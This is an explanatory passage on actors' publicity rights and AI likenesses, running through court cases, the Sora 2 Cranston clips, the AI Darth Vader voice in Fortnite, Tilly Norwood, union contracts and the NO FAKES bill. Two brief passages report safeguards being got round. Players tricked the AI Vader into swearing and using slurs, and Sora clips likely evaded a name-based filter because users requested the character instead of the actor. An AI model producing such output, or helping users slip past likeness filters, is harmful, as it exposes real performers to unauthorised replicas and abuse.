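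George McFarland became famous as a small child playing Spanky in the *Our Gang* comedies, and kept the nickname for life. A New Jersey restaurant called itself Spanky McFarland's and decorated its walls with pictures from the series. When McFarland sued, the owner argued that he had signed away his rights in Spanky to the studio in the 1930s. In *McFarland v. Miller* (1994), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and neighbouring states, held that an actor whose screen persona has become inseparable from his own public image can stop someone with no rights to that persona from using it. The restaurant owner had no licence from the studio, so the court did not have to decide whether McFarland could also have stopped a company that had one.

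Who is asking therefore matters as much as the role. Cranston did not create Walter White, and he was well known before *Breaking Bad* as the father in the comedy *Malcolm in the Middle*, so he is closer to Lugosi than to Laurel and Hardy. But a soap maker without a licence is in the same position as the owner of Spanky McFarland's. A comedian who performs as an invented version of himself has the strongest claim, so a model should treat a request for that character as a request for the person.

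### Peter Cushing and Grand Moff Tarkin

England has no general right of publicity, and a long dispute there over a digitally recreated actor depended on a contract. Peter Cushing, who died in 1994, played Grand Moff Tarkin, the commander of the Death Star, in the first *Star Wars* film in 1977. For *Rogue One* (2016), set just before the original, the producers used computer effects to put Cushing's face on another actor, with the permission of Cushing's estate.

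Tyburn Film Productions objected to Lucasfilm's recreation of Peter Cushing. In 1993, it had hired Cushing, who was terminally ill, for a television film. He agreed that Tyburn could complete his performance with special effects if he could not finish, and that if the film was never made, he would not let anyone else recreate him by such means without Tyburn's consent. The film was never made. Tyburn sued his estate for breaking this promise, and the claim was settled. It also sued Lucasfilm and its production company, Lunak, for unjust enrichment, a claim to recover a benefit gained at the claimant's expense.

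Two judges let the claim against the film-makers continue because claims of this type depend heavily on their facts. In December 2025, the Court of Appeal ended it without a trial in *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Limited v Tyburn Film Productions Limited* (2025). The court reasoned that Tyburn had only a promise from Cushing and his company, and that nothing had passed from Tyburn to the film-makers when the estate gave its permission. At most, the estate had broken its contract. *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Ltd and another v Tyburn Film Productions Limited* (2026) records that the UK Supreme Court refused Tyburn permission to appeal on 6 May 2026.

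In the chewing gum case of 1953, an exclusive contract with a ball-player gave Haelan a right it could enforce against a rival. Tyburn's contract gave it no such right against Lucasfilm. The contracts differed, since Tyburn had a promise that Cushing would refuse others and Haelan had the exclusive use of photographs. Still, a producer in England who gets an estate's consent is fairly safe from claims by a company that had an earlier contract with the actor. A producer who knew about the earlier promise might face a claim for persuading the estate to break it.

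The courts did not decide whether Lucasfilm, which owned the character Tarkin, needed permission from the estate of Peter Cushing, who played him. Earlier in the case, in the High Court's *Tyburn Film Productions Ltd v Broughton*, the defendants said that a 1976 agreement with Cushing's company had already given them the right to recreate him.

English law is stricter about footage of a real performance. After the death of Peter Sellers, who played Inspector Clouseau in the *Pink Panther* films, the producers made *Trail of the Pink Panther* from existing footage of him. The trial judge awarded his representatives $1 million and a limited share of the profits, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in *Rickless v United Artists Corporation*. That ruling concerned recordings of Sellers at work. It may not apply to a model that generates a new Clouseau with his face, because the model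 would not necessarily use any such recording.

### Cranston in Sora 2

The Sora 2 clips of October 2025 raised the same problem as the *Cheers* robots, but with no licence from either the actor or the character's owner. Berklee Online's *What OpenAI’s Sora 2 Means for Musicians* described Michael Jackson "hanging out with Walter White" in one of the best-known clips. According to Briefly's *Bryan Cranston thanks OpenAI for cracking down on Sora 2 deepfakes*, the *Los Angeles Times* described what seems to be the same clip as Jackson taking a selfie video with an image of Bryan Cranston. Both descriptions are correct, but the choice between them mattered under OpenAI's policy, which required living people to opt in and had separate rules for copyrighted characters.

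On 20 October 2025, after Cranston's complaint, SAG-AFTRA published a joint statement with OpenAI, Cranston, the talent agencies UTA and CAA, and the agencies' trade association. They called the clips unintentional (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). OpenAI, which had already strengthened its safeguards, promised to respond quickly to complaints. All the parties endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress against unauthorised digital replicas. Cranston thanked the company and said he had been worried for all performers.

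The statement covers only voice and likeness, not Walter White as a character, and no studio signed it. Separately, OpenAI said it would block well-known characters on Sora's public feed, according to Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025). The signatories did not explain how the clips got past OpenAI's existing rule. One likely way is that users asked for the character by name. Most pictures of Walter White show Cranston, so a model trained on them will tend to generate the actor's face even when a user names only the character, and a filter that looks for "Bryan Cranston" would miss that request.

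The opposite case also appeared on Sora. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* described videos of the cartoon characters Rick and Morty cooking blue meth like Walt and Jesse in *Breaking Bad*. Viewers knew which series the joke came from, but no actor's face appeared. Cranston would have little to complain about, but the owners of both series might object.

OpenAI has since shut down Sora, which became unavailable on 26 April 2026. In October, Alcolea (2026) reported in *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo* that the company planned to bring it back as a tool for Hollywood. Like Host, a studio that used such a tool on its own characters would have the rights to the role but would need to check whether its contract covered the actor's face.

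### Darth Vader's voice

In May 2025 Epic Games added Darth Vader to its online game *Fortnite* as an AI character who could talk with players in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. Disney announced that Epic had consulted closely with his family, who said he had always wanted fans to keep hearing the voice. Jones had also agreed to this kind of use himself. Carcasole reported in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* that Jones had signed a deal letting the voice company Respeecher work from his archived recordings.

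Epic therefore had permission for both the character and the voice. On 19 May the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, still filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces American labour law. In its *Charge Against Employer* (2025), the union alleged that Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, had used AI voices to replace union members' work without notice or bargaining. In a public statement, the union welcomed the right of members and their estates to control digital replicas, but explained that the work it meant was that of other actors, who had previously earned money by matching Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in video games.

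These actors had no claim to the character or to Jones's voice, and a check for recognisable people would not reveal their interest. That interest comes from a labour agreement that binds only the companies that signed it. A model maker could not be expected to detect it from a request, but a studio or games company that uses the model should ask about it.

SAG-AFTRA reportedly withdrew the charge by the end of July 2025, shortly after its members ratified a new video game agreement that requires consent and disclosure for AI replicas. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) based its report of the withdrawal on leakers' posts and noted that neither side had confirmed it.

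Consent also did not settle what the voice could say. Players tricked the AI Vader into swearing and using slurs, and Epic had to issue a fix within days, according to PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic*. An actor can refuse to record a line, but the permission for an interactive replica has to set such limits in advance, and the company has to test whether they hold. The problem may spread, since in April 2026 Epic began letting *Fortnite*'s creators add their own AI characters.

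### Whose permission matters for each kind of role

Vader also shows why the kind of role matters. In the original films, David Prowse wore the armour and Jones supplied the voice. A silent picture of Vader in his helmet doesn't resemble either man closely enough for a viewer to name the actor, so only the character's owner has much to license. If the content includes Vader's voice, Jones's family has an interest too.

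The table sorts roles this way. It applies to characters still in copyright that are used in advertising or merchandise, where the actor's claim is strongest. "Owner" means the owner of the character.

| Kind of role | Example | Whose permission matters | What a model can still draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor's own face | Walter White | The owner for the role and the actor for the face | With the owner's licence, the character with a clearly different face |
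| Heavy make-up or a mask | Darth Vader in his helmet | The owner, and also the actor if their features show through | With the owner's licence, the mask or make-up on a face or body that does not suggest the actor |
| Voice only | Darth Vader speaking | The owner for the role, and the speaker or their heirs for the voice | With the owner's licence, the character in silence or with a voice that does not imitate the speaker |
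| A role played by several actors | Willy Wonka | The owner, and any actor whom the result resembles | With the owner's licence, the character with a new face and voice |
| An animated figure | Woody in *Toy Story* | The owner, and the voice actor if the figure uses their voice | With the owner's licence, the figure in silence or with a new voice |

Without a licence from the character's owner, a model can safely use only the general idea, such as a teacher who turns to crime, unless an exception such as fair use applies. It can create a new teacher for the user with a different name, look and story.

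How well make-up separates a character from the actor is a matter of degree. Vader's helmet hides the actor's whole face, but face paint can leave the jaw, eyes and smile easy to recognise. As with voices, the test is whether people recognise the actor. If they still do, the drawing needs a different face under the same paint.

When several actors have played a character, imitating one of them is more clearly a choice. Gene Wilder, Johnny Depp and Timothée Chalamet have all played Willy Wonka, so a new Wonka doesn't need to imitate any of them. Ulanoff (2026), in *Soulless AI Gene Wilder voice is the worst example of AI slop*, criticised Netflix for using an AI recreation of Wilder's voice in a reality show based on *Willy Wonka and the Chocolate Factory*. Netflix could have used whatever rights it had in Wonka with another voice. Likewise, a request for "Wonka" should not produce Wilder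 by default, and a user who wants him in an advertisement should need permission from whoever controls his rights.

The actor's interests are easiest to separate from the studio's when the character is animated, because the studio's artists made the face. Tom Hanks, the voice of Woody, called the idea of AI recreating the character without him "a scary thought" (Schwartz, 2026, *Tom Hanks says AI recreating Woody without him is 'a scary thought'*). Pixar can draw Woody without Hanks and can hire somebody else to voice him, as Hanks's brother Jim has done for years in video games and toys. Cloning Tom Hanks's voice is different because it would use his own recordings, and owning the character does not by itself give Pixar the right to do that.

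## Composite and invented people

A film-maker who wants to avoid trouble with studios or actors can invent both the role and the face, as in the request for an actress who does not exist. The face may still resemble a real person. The film-maker may have copied someone and changed the name, as novelists have long done with people they knew. She may also have blended several people, or the resemblance may be a coincidence. Any of these could produce the same picture, so someone who sees only the picture cannot tell which happened.

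### Disguised portraits

Libel law has dealt with disguised portraits in novels. Paul Bindrim, a California psychologist, ran group therapy sessions in the nude. According to Quimbee's *Bindrim v. Mitchell*, the novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell enrolled after claiming that she had come only for the therapy. She also signed a contract not to write about the sessions, according to StudyBuddy Pro's case summary. She then wrote *Touching*, a novel about a nude therapy group, for the publisher Doubleday. Its therapist, Dr Simon Herford, has long white hair and swears at his patients, whereas Bindrim had short hair and said he did not use such language.

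In 1979 a California appeals court voted two to one to uphold a verdict for Bindrim against Mitchell over her novel. The court asked whether a reasonable reader would take the character Herford to be Bindrim, behaving as the book described. The judges compared the novel with tape recordings of real sessions, and people who knew Bindrim's work testified that they had recognised him. The majority found that Herford differed from Bindrim only in his looks and in being a psychiatrist instead of a psychologist. Mitchell could not claim an honest mistake, because she had attended a session. The dissenting judge worried that the ruling threatened any novel that criticised a method of treatment, since readers would always connect the method with whoever was known for it.

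The plaintiff in a similar New York case lost. *Primary Colors* (1996), a novel by the journalist Joe Klein, follows a Southern governor running for president. Klein admitted that he had based it on Bill Clinton's first presidential campaign. In the book, the governor visits a library in Harlem and meets a librarian, Ms. Baum, who later comes out of his hotel bedroom with him, looking dazed. Clinton had visited a Harlem library during his campaign, and Daria Carter-Clark, who worked there, sued for libel. Everyone involved agreed that she had never had an intimate relationship with Clinton.

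Justice Richard Braun dismissed Carter-Clark's case without a trial in 2003 (FindLaw, *Carter-Clark v. Random House, Inc.*). Under New York law, a reader who knows the real person must have "no difficulty linking the two", and superficial similarities are not enough. Braun noted that the character, Ms. Baum, had a different name and job, sat on a union board that Carter-Clark did not, and appeared on only nine pages with hardly any physical description. He compared the case with the earlier *Springer v. Viking Press*, in which the plaintiff lost even though a character shared the plaintiff's first name, height, weight, build and hobbies.

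In *Carter-Clark v Random House, Inc* (2005), the New York Appellate Division, First Department, upheld the ruling. The appeal judges accepted that real people and events had inspired the book but still treated it as fiction. Their opinion makes the resemblance look closer than Braun's does. It describes Carter-Clark as site adviser for the library's adult literacy programme, and Ms. Baum runs such a programme. With the Harlem library and the candidate's visit as further similarities, Carter-Clark's colleagues may well have thought of her, but New York's test requires more than that.

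The two cases differ in how much of the real person the writer used. Mitchell copied Bindrim's unusual method in detail and built the book around it, whereas Klein used a place and an event, with a minor character attached. A new name, job or face makes the real person harder to recognise, but invented misconduct does not hide someone readers already recognise, and it supplies the false statement required for a libel claim. If a user asks a model for a villain based on a former boss, the model should change the details that identify the boss, such as the workplace and career, as well as the name.

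Libel is only one possible claim. DC Comics turned the real musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm villains, and in a case like that a court may also consider how much the artist has added to their likenesses.

### A generic young woman

The actress Lindsay Lohan objected to Lacey Jonas, a character in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* who hides from photographers in an alley and introduces herself as an "actress slash singer" and the "voice of a generation". Lohan also objected to two drawings of a blonde woman used on the game's billboards, discs and packaging. In one, a policewoman searches the woman, who wears a fedora and large sunglasses. In the other, the woman takes a selfie in a red bikini.

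In *Lohan v Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc* (Fahey, 2018), New York's highest court held that a computer-generated figure can count as a "portrait" under the state's 1903 privacy statute. Judge Eugene Fahey pointed out that federal judges had already applied the statute to a cartoon and to a picture in *Playgirl* that was part photograph and part drawing. The picture showed a nude boxer in the corner of a ring, and the text beside it identified him as Muhammad Ali by calling him "the Greatest".

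Lohan lost because the court did not think anyone could recognise her. A judge must look at the "quality and quantity of the identifiable characteristics" in the picture before a jury can consider it, and the person must be identifiable from the picture alone. The court found only a generic woman in her twenties with no particular physical features. The company had not used Lohan's name or photograph, and she did not dispute that the voice was somebody else's. On the same day, the New York Court of Appeals (2018) decided a second case about the same game. Karen Gravano, the daughter of a Mafia informer, complained of a character whose life story resembled hers, and the court held that she was not recognisable either.

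The court treated the question as one about physical features, and on that basis the result is right. It did not ask whether the designers had Lohan in mind, although a famous actress and singer fleeing photographers would have reminded many players of her in 2013. A court that followed the ruling for Vanna White might have given more weight to the combination of traits. The decision supports letting a model create stock characters. A model can give a user a starlet who is tired of photographers, provided that it does not add a particular star's face or the details of her life.

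### Tilly Norwood

The best-known invented performer is Tilly Norwood. Eline van der Velden, a Dutch actress and producer, introduced the character in July 2025 through her London company, Particle6. Few people noticed until September, when van der Velden said at an industry event in Zurich that talent agencies were interested in representing Norwood. Fortune (2025) reported that SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was not an actor but a character from a computer program trained on performers' work, and that the union opposed "the replacement of human performers by synthetics". Van der Velden answered that Norwood was a piece of art and not a replacement for anyone, and compared AI to animation and puppetry.

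Briony Monroe, a 28-year-old performer, told STV News in *I believe my face was used to create an AI actress* that she had to sit down when she first saw Norwood. She was struck most by a medieval-themed picture on Norwood's Instagram page. Particle6 called the likeness coincidental and said it had designed Norwood from scratch, without using Monroe's image, voice or personal data in any way. The British actors' union Equity took legal advice on Monroe's behalf.

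Monroe also said that Norwood's face changes in every clip. This makes it harder to say that Norwood looks like Monroe, since one picture may resemble her and the next may not. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that social media users saw the resemblance but also thought Norwood looked like the film star Florence Pugh.

SAG-AFTRA's complaint is about training and Monroe's is about resemblance, and either could be right without the other. If a company trained a model on thousands of actors' films without permission, those actors have a grievance even if the model's invented actress looks like none of them. A model that has never processed a picture of Monroe could still generate a face like hers. The complaints also need different evidence, because a side-by-side comparison of faces is weak evidence of what a model was trained on. Establishing that would require the developer's records.

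The distinction also affects how to read Particle6's denial. A studio that uses another company's image generator knows what it typed and which pictures it uploaded, but usually not what the generator was trained on. Particle6 can therefore vouch for its own design work but cannot rule out that the training data included a picture of Monroe. This matters legally because Britain has no right of publicity, so Monroe may have to rely on data protection law. She would then need evidence that somebody had processed her pictures, and resemblance is weak evidence of that.

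In July 2026 Particle6 announced Norwood's first feature film, *Misaligned*, in which she is to play an AI with access to other people's childhoods, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. Van der Velden presented her again at the Zurich Film Festival in September. In November, Jim Edwards interviewed her at a technology conference in Lisbon and learned that her personality is a 15-page prompt that runs on any major language model (*AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies*, 2026). Her website now presents her as an "awareness project" that calls for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. Van der Velden and the union now agree at least that such rules are needed.

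### The actors' contracts

The union had bargained over invented performers before Norwood appeared. During the 2023 strike, its negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said that a studio using "Brad Pitt's smile and Jennifer Aniston's eyes" would need both actors' consent. According to the Taipei Times (2023), he told reporters after the deal that studios must get permission from every actor whose features they use.

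The clause the parties agreed to is narrower. According to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), a producer needs a performer's consent if it names the performer and a facial feature in a prompt to a generative AI system, and the result has a main facial feature (eyes, nose, ears or mouth) that people can recognise as the performer's. A prompt for "Jennifer Aniston's eyes" requires her consent if the eyes are recognisable as hers. A prompt that describes her eyes without naming her does not, however closely the result matches, and neither does an uploaded photograph with no name, on a literal reading of the clause. The rule is easy to apply because the producer's prompts can settle most disputes, but a producer can also avoid it by rewording the prompt.

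The same contract defines a synthetic performer as a digital figure that gives the clear impression of a real performer, is not recognisable as any identifiable one, and is not voiced by a person. A SAG-AFTRA bulletin adds that a figure made to resemble an actual performer is a digital replica, which falls under stricter rules. An accidental lookalike fits neither definition well, because it is recognisable but nobody made it to resemble the performer. An arbitrator might have to decide how to classify it.

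SAG-AFTRA members ratified a new four-year contract in June 2026 with 91.42 per cent of the vote, according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Producers now say they do not intend to use a "synthetic", as the contract calls it, in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that the producer must compare the synthetic with what a digital replica of a real actor could do. If a producer breaks the rules, the union can seek damages greater than a human actor's pay for the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* called the phrase "significant additional value" very subjective.

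The agents' summary lists no change to the 2023 rule on facial features. The earlier contract committed the parties to meet regularly about possible payment for AI training. The new one also requires producers to notify the union, and discuss the deal if asked, when they sell an outside company a licence to train a public AI system on performances.

### Disclosure in New York advertisements

Since June 2026, New York has required anyone who produces an advertisement to disclose conspicuously any synthetic performer they know it contains. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements, as well as advertisements for films, television programmes and games in which the performer appears in the same way. A trailer for *Misaligned* would therefore need no notice, but a soap advertisement with Norwood would.

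New York's definition, like the union's, covers only figures who are not recognisable as an identifiable performer. If the woman in the soap advertisement looks like a working actress, the disclosure law may not apply, and the advertiser may face a publicity claim instead. A notice would not defeat that claim. Viewers would learn from it that no human performed, but not whether the figure was modelled on a real person's face.

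### Coincidence in the NO FAKES bill

In June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version of the NO FAKES bill that would give everyone a right over digital replicas of themselves. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) contains an exception for a "purely coincidental" resemblance, but only if the real person has not achieved public recognition or their voice or likeness has no commercial value.

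The exception would not protect a studio whose invented actress happens to look like Florence Pugh, since Pugh is famous and her face is valuable. It would protect the studio if the invented actress looked like a little-known performer, even one who earns a living from her face, because a lack of public recognition is enough by itself. The bill does not define public recognition, so lawyers in a case like Monroe's would argue over how well known an actress has to be to count as publicly recognized.

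Another clause makes this less harsh on a studio that has accidentally drawn a star. A studio or an individual user would be liable only if they knew that the material was an unauthorised replica, or deliberately avoided knowing. They would also escape liability if they acted to remove it as soon as feasible after learning of the violation. In practice, liability would depend more on what the studio did after the first letter from the star's lawyer than on the original coincidence. A studio that had already released the film would have to withdraw it, change the face or contest the resemblance.

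The bill also provides that a disclaimer is not evidence that a resemblance is coincidental. Klein's novel carried a note that its characters were not real, and Braun gave the note some weight without treating it as decisive. The Senate's stricter approach makes sense for AI-generated faces, because a company can attach the same disclaimer to every picture, including those that copy a real person.

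### How many people an invented face matches

The error rate of face-matching software can be used to estimate how often an invented face should match a real person by coincidence. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, the rate the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets when it tests such software on visa photographs. Comparing one invented face with all 330 million people in the United States should then produce about 330 matches. Comparing it with 10,000 famous people should produce 0.01 matches on average, or one for every hundred invented faces. For police mugshots, NIST uses a looser rate of one in 100,000, which would give 3,300 matches in the whole population and 0.1 among the famous.

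These rates are averages that include pairs the software almost never confuses, such as an old man and a young woman. Most errors involve two people of the same sex, similar age and the same ethnic group, because they differ in fewer of the features the software relies on. Suppose the population consists of 20 equal groups of similar people and all errors occur within a group. The error rate inside each group must then be 20 in a million to produce an overall average of one in a million. The invented actress still has 330 matches, but all are among the 16.5 million people in her own group.

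The expected number of matches depends on how many famous people belong to her group. If the group supplied its proportionate 500 of the 10,000, she would match 0.01 of them on average, as before. But if film and television favour young women of her type and 2,000 of the famous belong to her group, she would match 0.04 on average, or one match for every 25 invented faces like hers.

Error rates also differ between groups. In a 2019 study for NIST, Patrick Grother and two colleagues tested 189 algorithms and found that false matches could be a hundred times as common for people from some countries as for others. With good photographs, false match rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did not have high rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training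 data is part of the cause. An automatic check for lookalikes would therefore raise more false alarms for some actresses than for others, so a tester should measure its error rate separately for each group.

Generated faces are not random draws from the population either. Famous people appear in training pictures far more often than anyone else, and a prompt for "a beautiful young Hollywood actress" steers the model towards them. The maker then chooses among the results and may, perhaps without noticing, prefer a face because it reminds her of a star. Repeated attempts add to the risk. A studio that generated 2,000 unrelated faces would expect about 20 chance matches with famous people, even at the rate of 0.01 each. CBS News reported that van der Velden's team went through some 2,000 iterations of Norwood. These were presumably variations on one idea, so the figure of 20 does not apply,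 but each new version or clip was another chance to resemble somebody.

Monroe's resemblance to Norwood is very weak evidence that Particle6 used her pictures. Even within her own group, the chance that an invented face would match her in particular is only about 20 in a million, but that figure is misleading because nobody chose Monroe in advance. At one false match in a million, an invented face should match almost 70 people in Britain, and any of them could have seen the pictures and complained. People are also likely to see a resemblance more readily than software with such a strict setting.

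A match with a star is stronger evidence that the star influenced the picture, because chance alone would produce one in only one of every 25 to 100 faces. It does not show whether the user asked for her or the model produced a similar face unprompted because hers appeared often in its training data. For someone less famous, evidence of copying has to be more specific, such as her name in a prompt, her photograph among the reference images, or a pose and costume that match one of her published pictures.

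Resemblance by itself can establish only that people recognise someone, but for some claims that is the main thing the person has to show. A studio that wants to prove the resemblance is a coincidence should keep its prompts, reference images and rejected versions.

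## Testing whether a work adds enough of its own

The maker of a work that evokes a real person can still win in court, because the First Amendment protects songs, comics, games and films even when they are sold. The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling on the human cannonball left most such conflicts open, so lower courts have devised their own tests for weighing that protection against the right of publicity. Advertisements for ordinary products get weaker protection, so the soap maker could expect little help from any of these tests.

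### The Three Stooges and the half-worm brothers

Gary Saderup sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a slapstick comedy act, without permission from Comedy III, the company that owned the dead comedians' publicity rights. The trial judge ordered him to pay his $75,000 profit and $150,000 in legal fees. An appeals court agreed, reasoning that copies made for sale are not in themselves speech. In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001), all seven justices of the Supreme Court of California rejected that reasoning, because a printed book deserves as much protection as its manuscript, but they still ruled against Saderup.

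Justice Stanley Mosk borrowed one idea from fair use, the rule that sometimes lets people copy a copyrighted work without permission. Judges deciding fair use ask, among other things, whether the new work is "transformative", meaning that it adds something with a new purpose or character. Mosk applied this idea to celebrities by asking whether the person's likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work or the work's "very sum and substance". If it is the sum and substance, the celebrity wins, however skilful the drawing. Judges are not to grade quality, so a vulgar work can pass. For close cases, Mosk added the question of whether the work sells mainly because the person is famous. If it does not, the artist generally wins, but a work that does may still be transformative.

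The reasoning behind the test is economic. A fan who wants a picture of the Stooges will not accept a grotesque distortion instead, so a distortion does little harm to sales of ordinary souvenirs, while a conventional portrait competes with them directly. Saderup complained that the test protects mocking portraits and punishes respectful ones. Mosk replied that anyone may want conventional pictures of celebrities, and the only issue is who gets the money for them.

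The weakest part of Mosk's opinion is his example of a portrait that might pass the test. He thought Andy Warhol's silkscreens of Marilyn Monroe and Elvis Presley could count as ironic comment on how fame dehumanises people. But Warhol worked from photographs and Saderup drew by hand, so the physical changes to the likeness cannot explain why only Warhol's work might pass. The difference lies in what critics have found in Warhol's pictures. A judge can hardly rely on that without judging art, and an unknown artist with the same idea would have no critics to cite.

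The court found its next case easy to decide. In the 1990s DC Comics published a western series about the gunfighter Jonah Hex in which two of the villains, Johnny and Edgar Autumn, are the offspring of a woman and a giant worm. They have long white hair and albino features, like the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, and one wears a tall hat like one Johnny Winter often wore. Hex and his companions shoot the Autumns in the last volume. The Winters sued, complaining that the comics portrayed them as depraved and subhuman.

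The Winter brothers lost unanimously in the Supreme Court of California's *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003). The comics plainly referred to them, but buyers were paying for a strange story, not pictures of two musicians. The brothers argued that the comics were not parody of them and that DC had used their names to attract buyers. The justices held that neither point mattered if the work was transformative. They added that a judge can often decide this by looking at the work, without a trial. That makes the test much cheaper for defendants than one that depends on evidence about buyers.

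### Players, singers and their avatars

Video games produced harder cases, because a game can copy a real person closely and still surround the copy with much invention. The singer Kierin Kirby sued Sega over Ulala, a dancing reporter in a game set in the 25th century. Ulala's hairstyle and clothes resembled Kirby's, and she used Kirby's phrases, such as "ooh la la" and "dee-lish". A California appeals court ruled for Sega in 2006, finding that Ulala's extremely tall, thin body, her dance moves and her job in space were unlike Kirby or anything she had done in public. According to the Third Circuit's review of earlier cases in *Hart v. Electronic Arts, Inc* (2013), the California judges held that new expression is enough even if it carries no message.

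The rock band No Doubt won a ruling against Activision in 2011. The members had agreed to appear in the game *Band Hero* and spent a day in a motion-capture studio so that their figures would look and move like them. They objected when they learned that players could make those figures sing songs the band had not approved. Players could also have the figures perform in outer space, but the judges ruled that the setting changed nothing important, since the figures were exact copies of the band doing what had made it famous.

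Two federal appeals courts followed this reasoning in 2013, in cases about Electronic Arts' *NCAA Football* series. The company had a licence for the colleges' names, uniforms and stadium songs but none for the players. The rules of college sport barred players from being paid for their fame. In the 2006 edition, the Rutgers University quarterback wore number 13, stood 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 197 pounds, like the team's real quarterback, Ryan Hart. The Arizona State quarterback likewise resembled Samuel Keller. According to the Ninth Circuit's *In re NCAA Student-Athlete Name & Likeness Licensing Litigation* (2013), the company sent questionnaires to teams' equipment managers to learn about players' distinctive habits. The company left players' names off the jerseys, but users could upload them.

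Both courts ruled for the players by two votes to one. In Hart's case, Judge Joseph Greenaway found that turning a man into a digital figure is no more a transformation than drawing him in charcoal. He found that the setting did not transform Hart either, because the digital Hart played college football in a copy of a college stadium. The company pointed out that users could edit the figure, but Greenaway replied that small edits left Hart recognisable and large ones turned him into someone else. He also reasoned that if an editing menu were enough, any company could copy whomever it liked as long as it included one.

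Electronic Arts also relied on everything else in the game, such as its graphics, sounds and invented seasons. Greenaway counted only what affected Hart's identity, because otherwise a company could put an unaltered celebrity in one part of a large, imaginative work and point to the rest. He did find the use of a photograph of Hart in a later edition protected, because it was a brief part of a montage that gave it further meaning.

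Judge Thomas Ambro, dissenting, accepted the transformative test but would have applied it to the whole game. His strongest example was a collage of images of the golfer Tiger Woods, which the Sixth Circuit had protected in 2003. The images of Woods were unaltered, but combining them created a new work about his win at the Masters tournament. Ambro did not see how the majority could explain that result by looking at the likeness alone. He also objected that the majority counted realism and profit against the game, when neither disqualifies a film or a biography from protection.

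Greenaway's rule and the Woods decision are consistent if the test is whether the surroundings change what the likeness conveys. The collage turned portraits of a golfer into an account of one tournament. The football video game surrounded Hart with much more invented material, but his likeness still conveyed only that he was the Rutgers quarterback.

### The hockey player and the dancers

Missouri's Supreme Court chose a different test in *Doe v. TCI Cablevision* (2003). The comic *Spawn* had a gangster named Anthony "Tony Twist" Twistelli, and Tony Twist was a professional hockey player known for fighting. The judges thought the transformative test too generous because many works are both expressive and commercial, so they asked which purpose predominates. Under their test, the person wins if a product mainly exploits the commercial value of their identity, even if it has some expressive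 content. Free speech counts for more when the product mainly comments on the person. The court ruled for Twist because the reference to him had very little literary value compared with its commercial value.

A comic about Twist's fights on the ice would presumably have done better. Oddly, though, DC Comics won even though its Autumn brothers shared hair, skin, first names and a hat with the Winters, while Twistelli's publisher lost over a character who shared a name and a rough manner with Twist. The Third Circuit refused Hart's request to use the Missouri test because it makes judges act as art critics, deciding how much each element of a work contributes. That objection is sound, but the transformative test has some of the same problem, as Mosk's remarks about Warhol show.

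The third test comes from a dispute over a film title. Federico Fellini's *Ginger and Fred* (1986) is about two Italian dancers who once made a living by imitating Ginger Rogers and Fred Astaire. Rogers sued the film's producers and distributors. In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, predicted that Oregon law would let a film use a celebrity's name in its title unless the title was "wholly unrelated" to the film or the film was a disguised advertisement. *Ginger and Fred* easily passed this test. The civil rights campaigner Rosa Parks later sued over a song called "Rosa Parks". In 2003 the Sixth Circuit refused to dismiss her claim without a trial because it was uncertain whether the title had anything to do with the lyrics.

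Electronic Arts argued that this test should cover the contents of a work as well as its title, and that a football player is obviously related to a football game. The Third Circuit replied that this would leave Hart unprotected in the market where his fame was worth most, since anything sold to football fans relates to football. The same logic would let a company release an album in a cloned singer's voice, because singers are related to songs. The test works better for titles, where it can identify cases in which someone has attached a famous name to an unrelated product.

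### Films about real people

Film-makers have done much better than game companies under this test. Sergeant Jeffrey Sarver led a bomb-disposal team in Iraq, and the journalist Mark Boal followed him there for an article in *Playboy*. Boal then wrote the film *The Hurt Locker* (2009), whose hero is a bomb-disposal sergeant. Sarver sued, saying that the hero was him and that several scenes made him look bad. The trial judge dismissed his claim because the screenplay, production and direction had added enough to transform his likeness.

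In the Ninth Circuit's *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), the appeal judges agreed with the result but for a different reason. They held that the First Amendment fully protected the film and that California could restrict it only for a compelling reason, which Sarver could not show. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Finds First Amendment Protects Against Right-of-Publicity Claim* (2017), this makes right-of-publicity claims over films presumptively unconstitutional. The law firm had an interest in that reading because it had defended Electronic Arts in both football cases and filed a brief for the film studios in Sarver's case.

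Two years later, in 2018, a California appeals court ruled on a claim by a much more famous person, the actress Olivia de Havilland. Catherine Zeta-Jones had played her in *Feud* (2017), a television drama about Bette Davis and Joan Crawford, and de Havilland sued the network FX for portraying her without her consent. The trial judge let the case continue, reasoning that FX had transformed nothing because it had tried to make the portrayal as realistic as possible. The appeal judges reversed that decision. They held that nobody, whether a film star or unknown, owns history, and noted that de Havilland's character was on screen for less than 17 of the series' 392 minutes.

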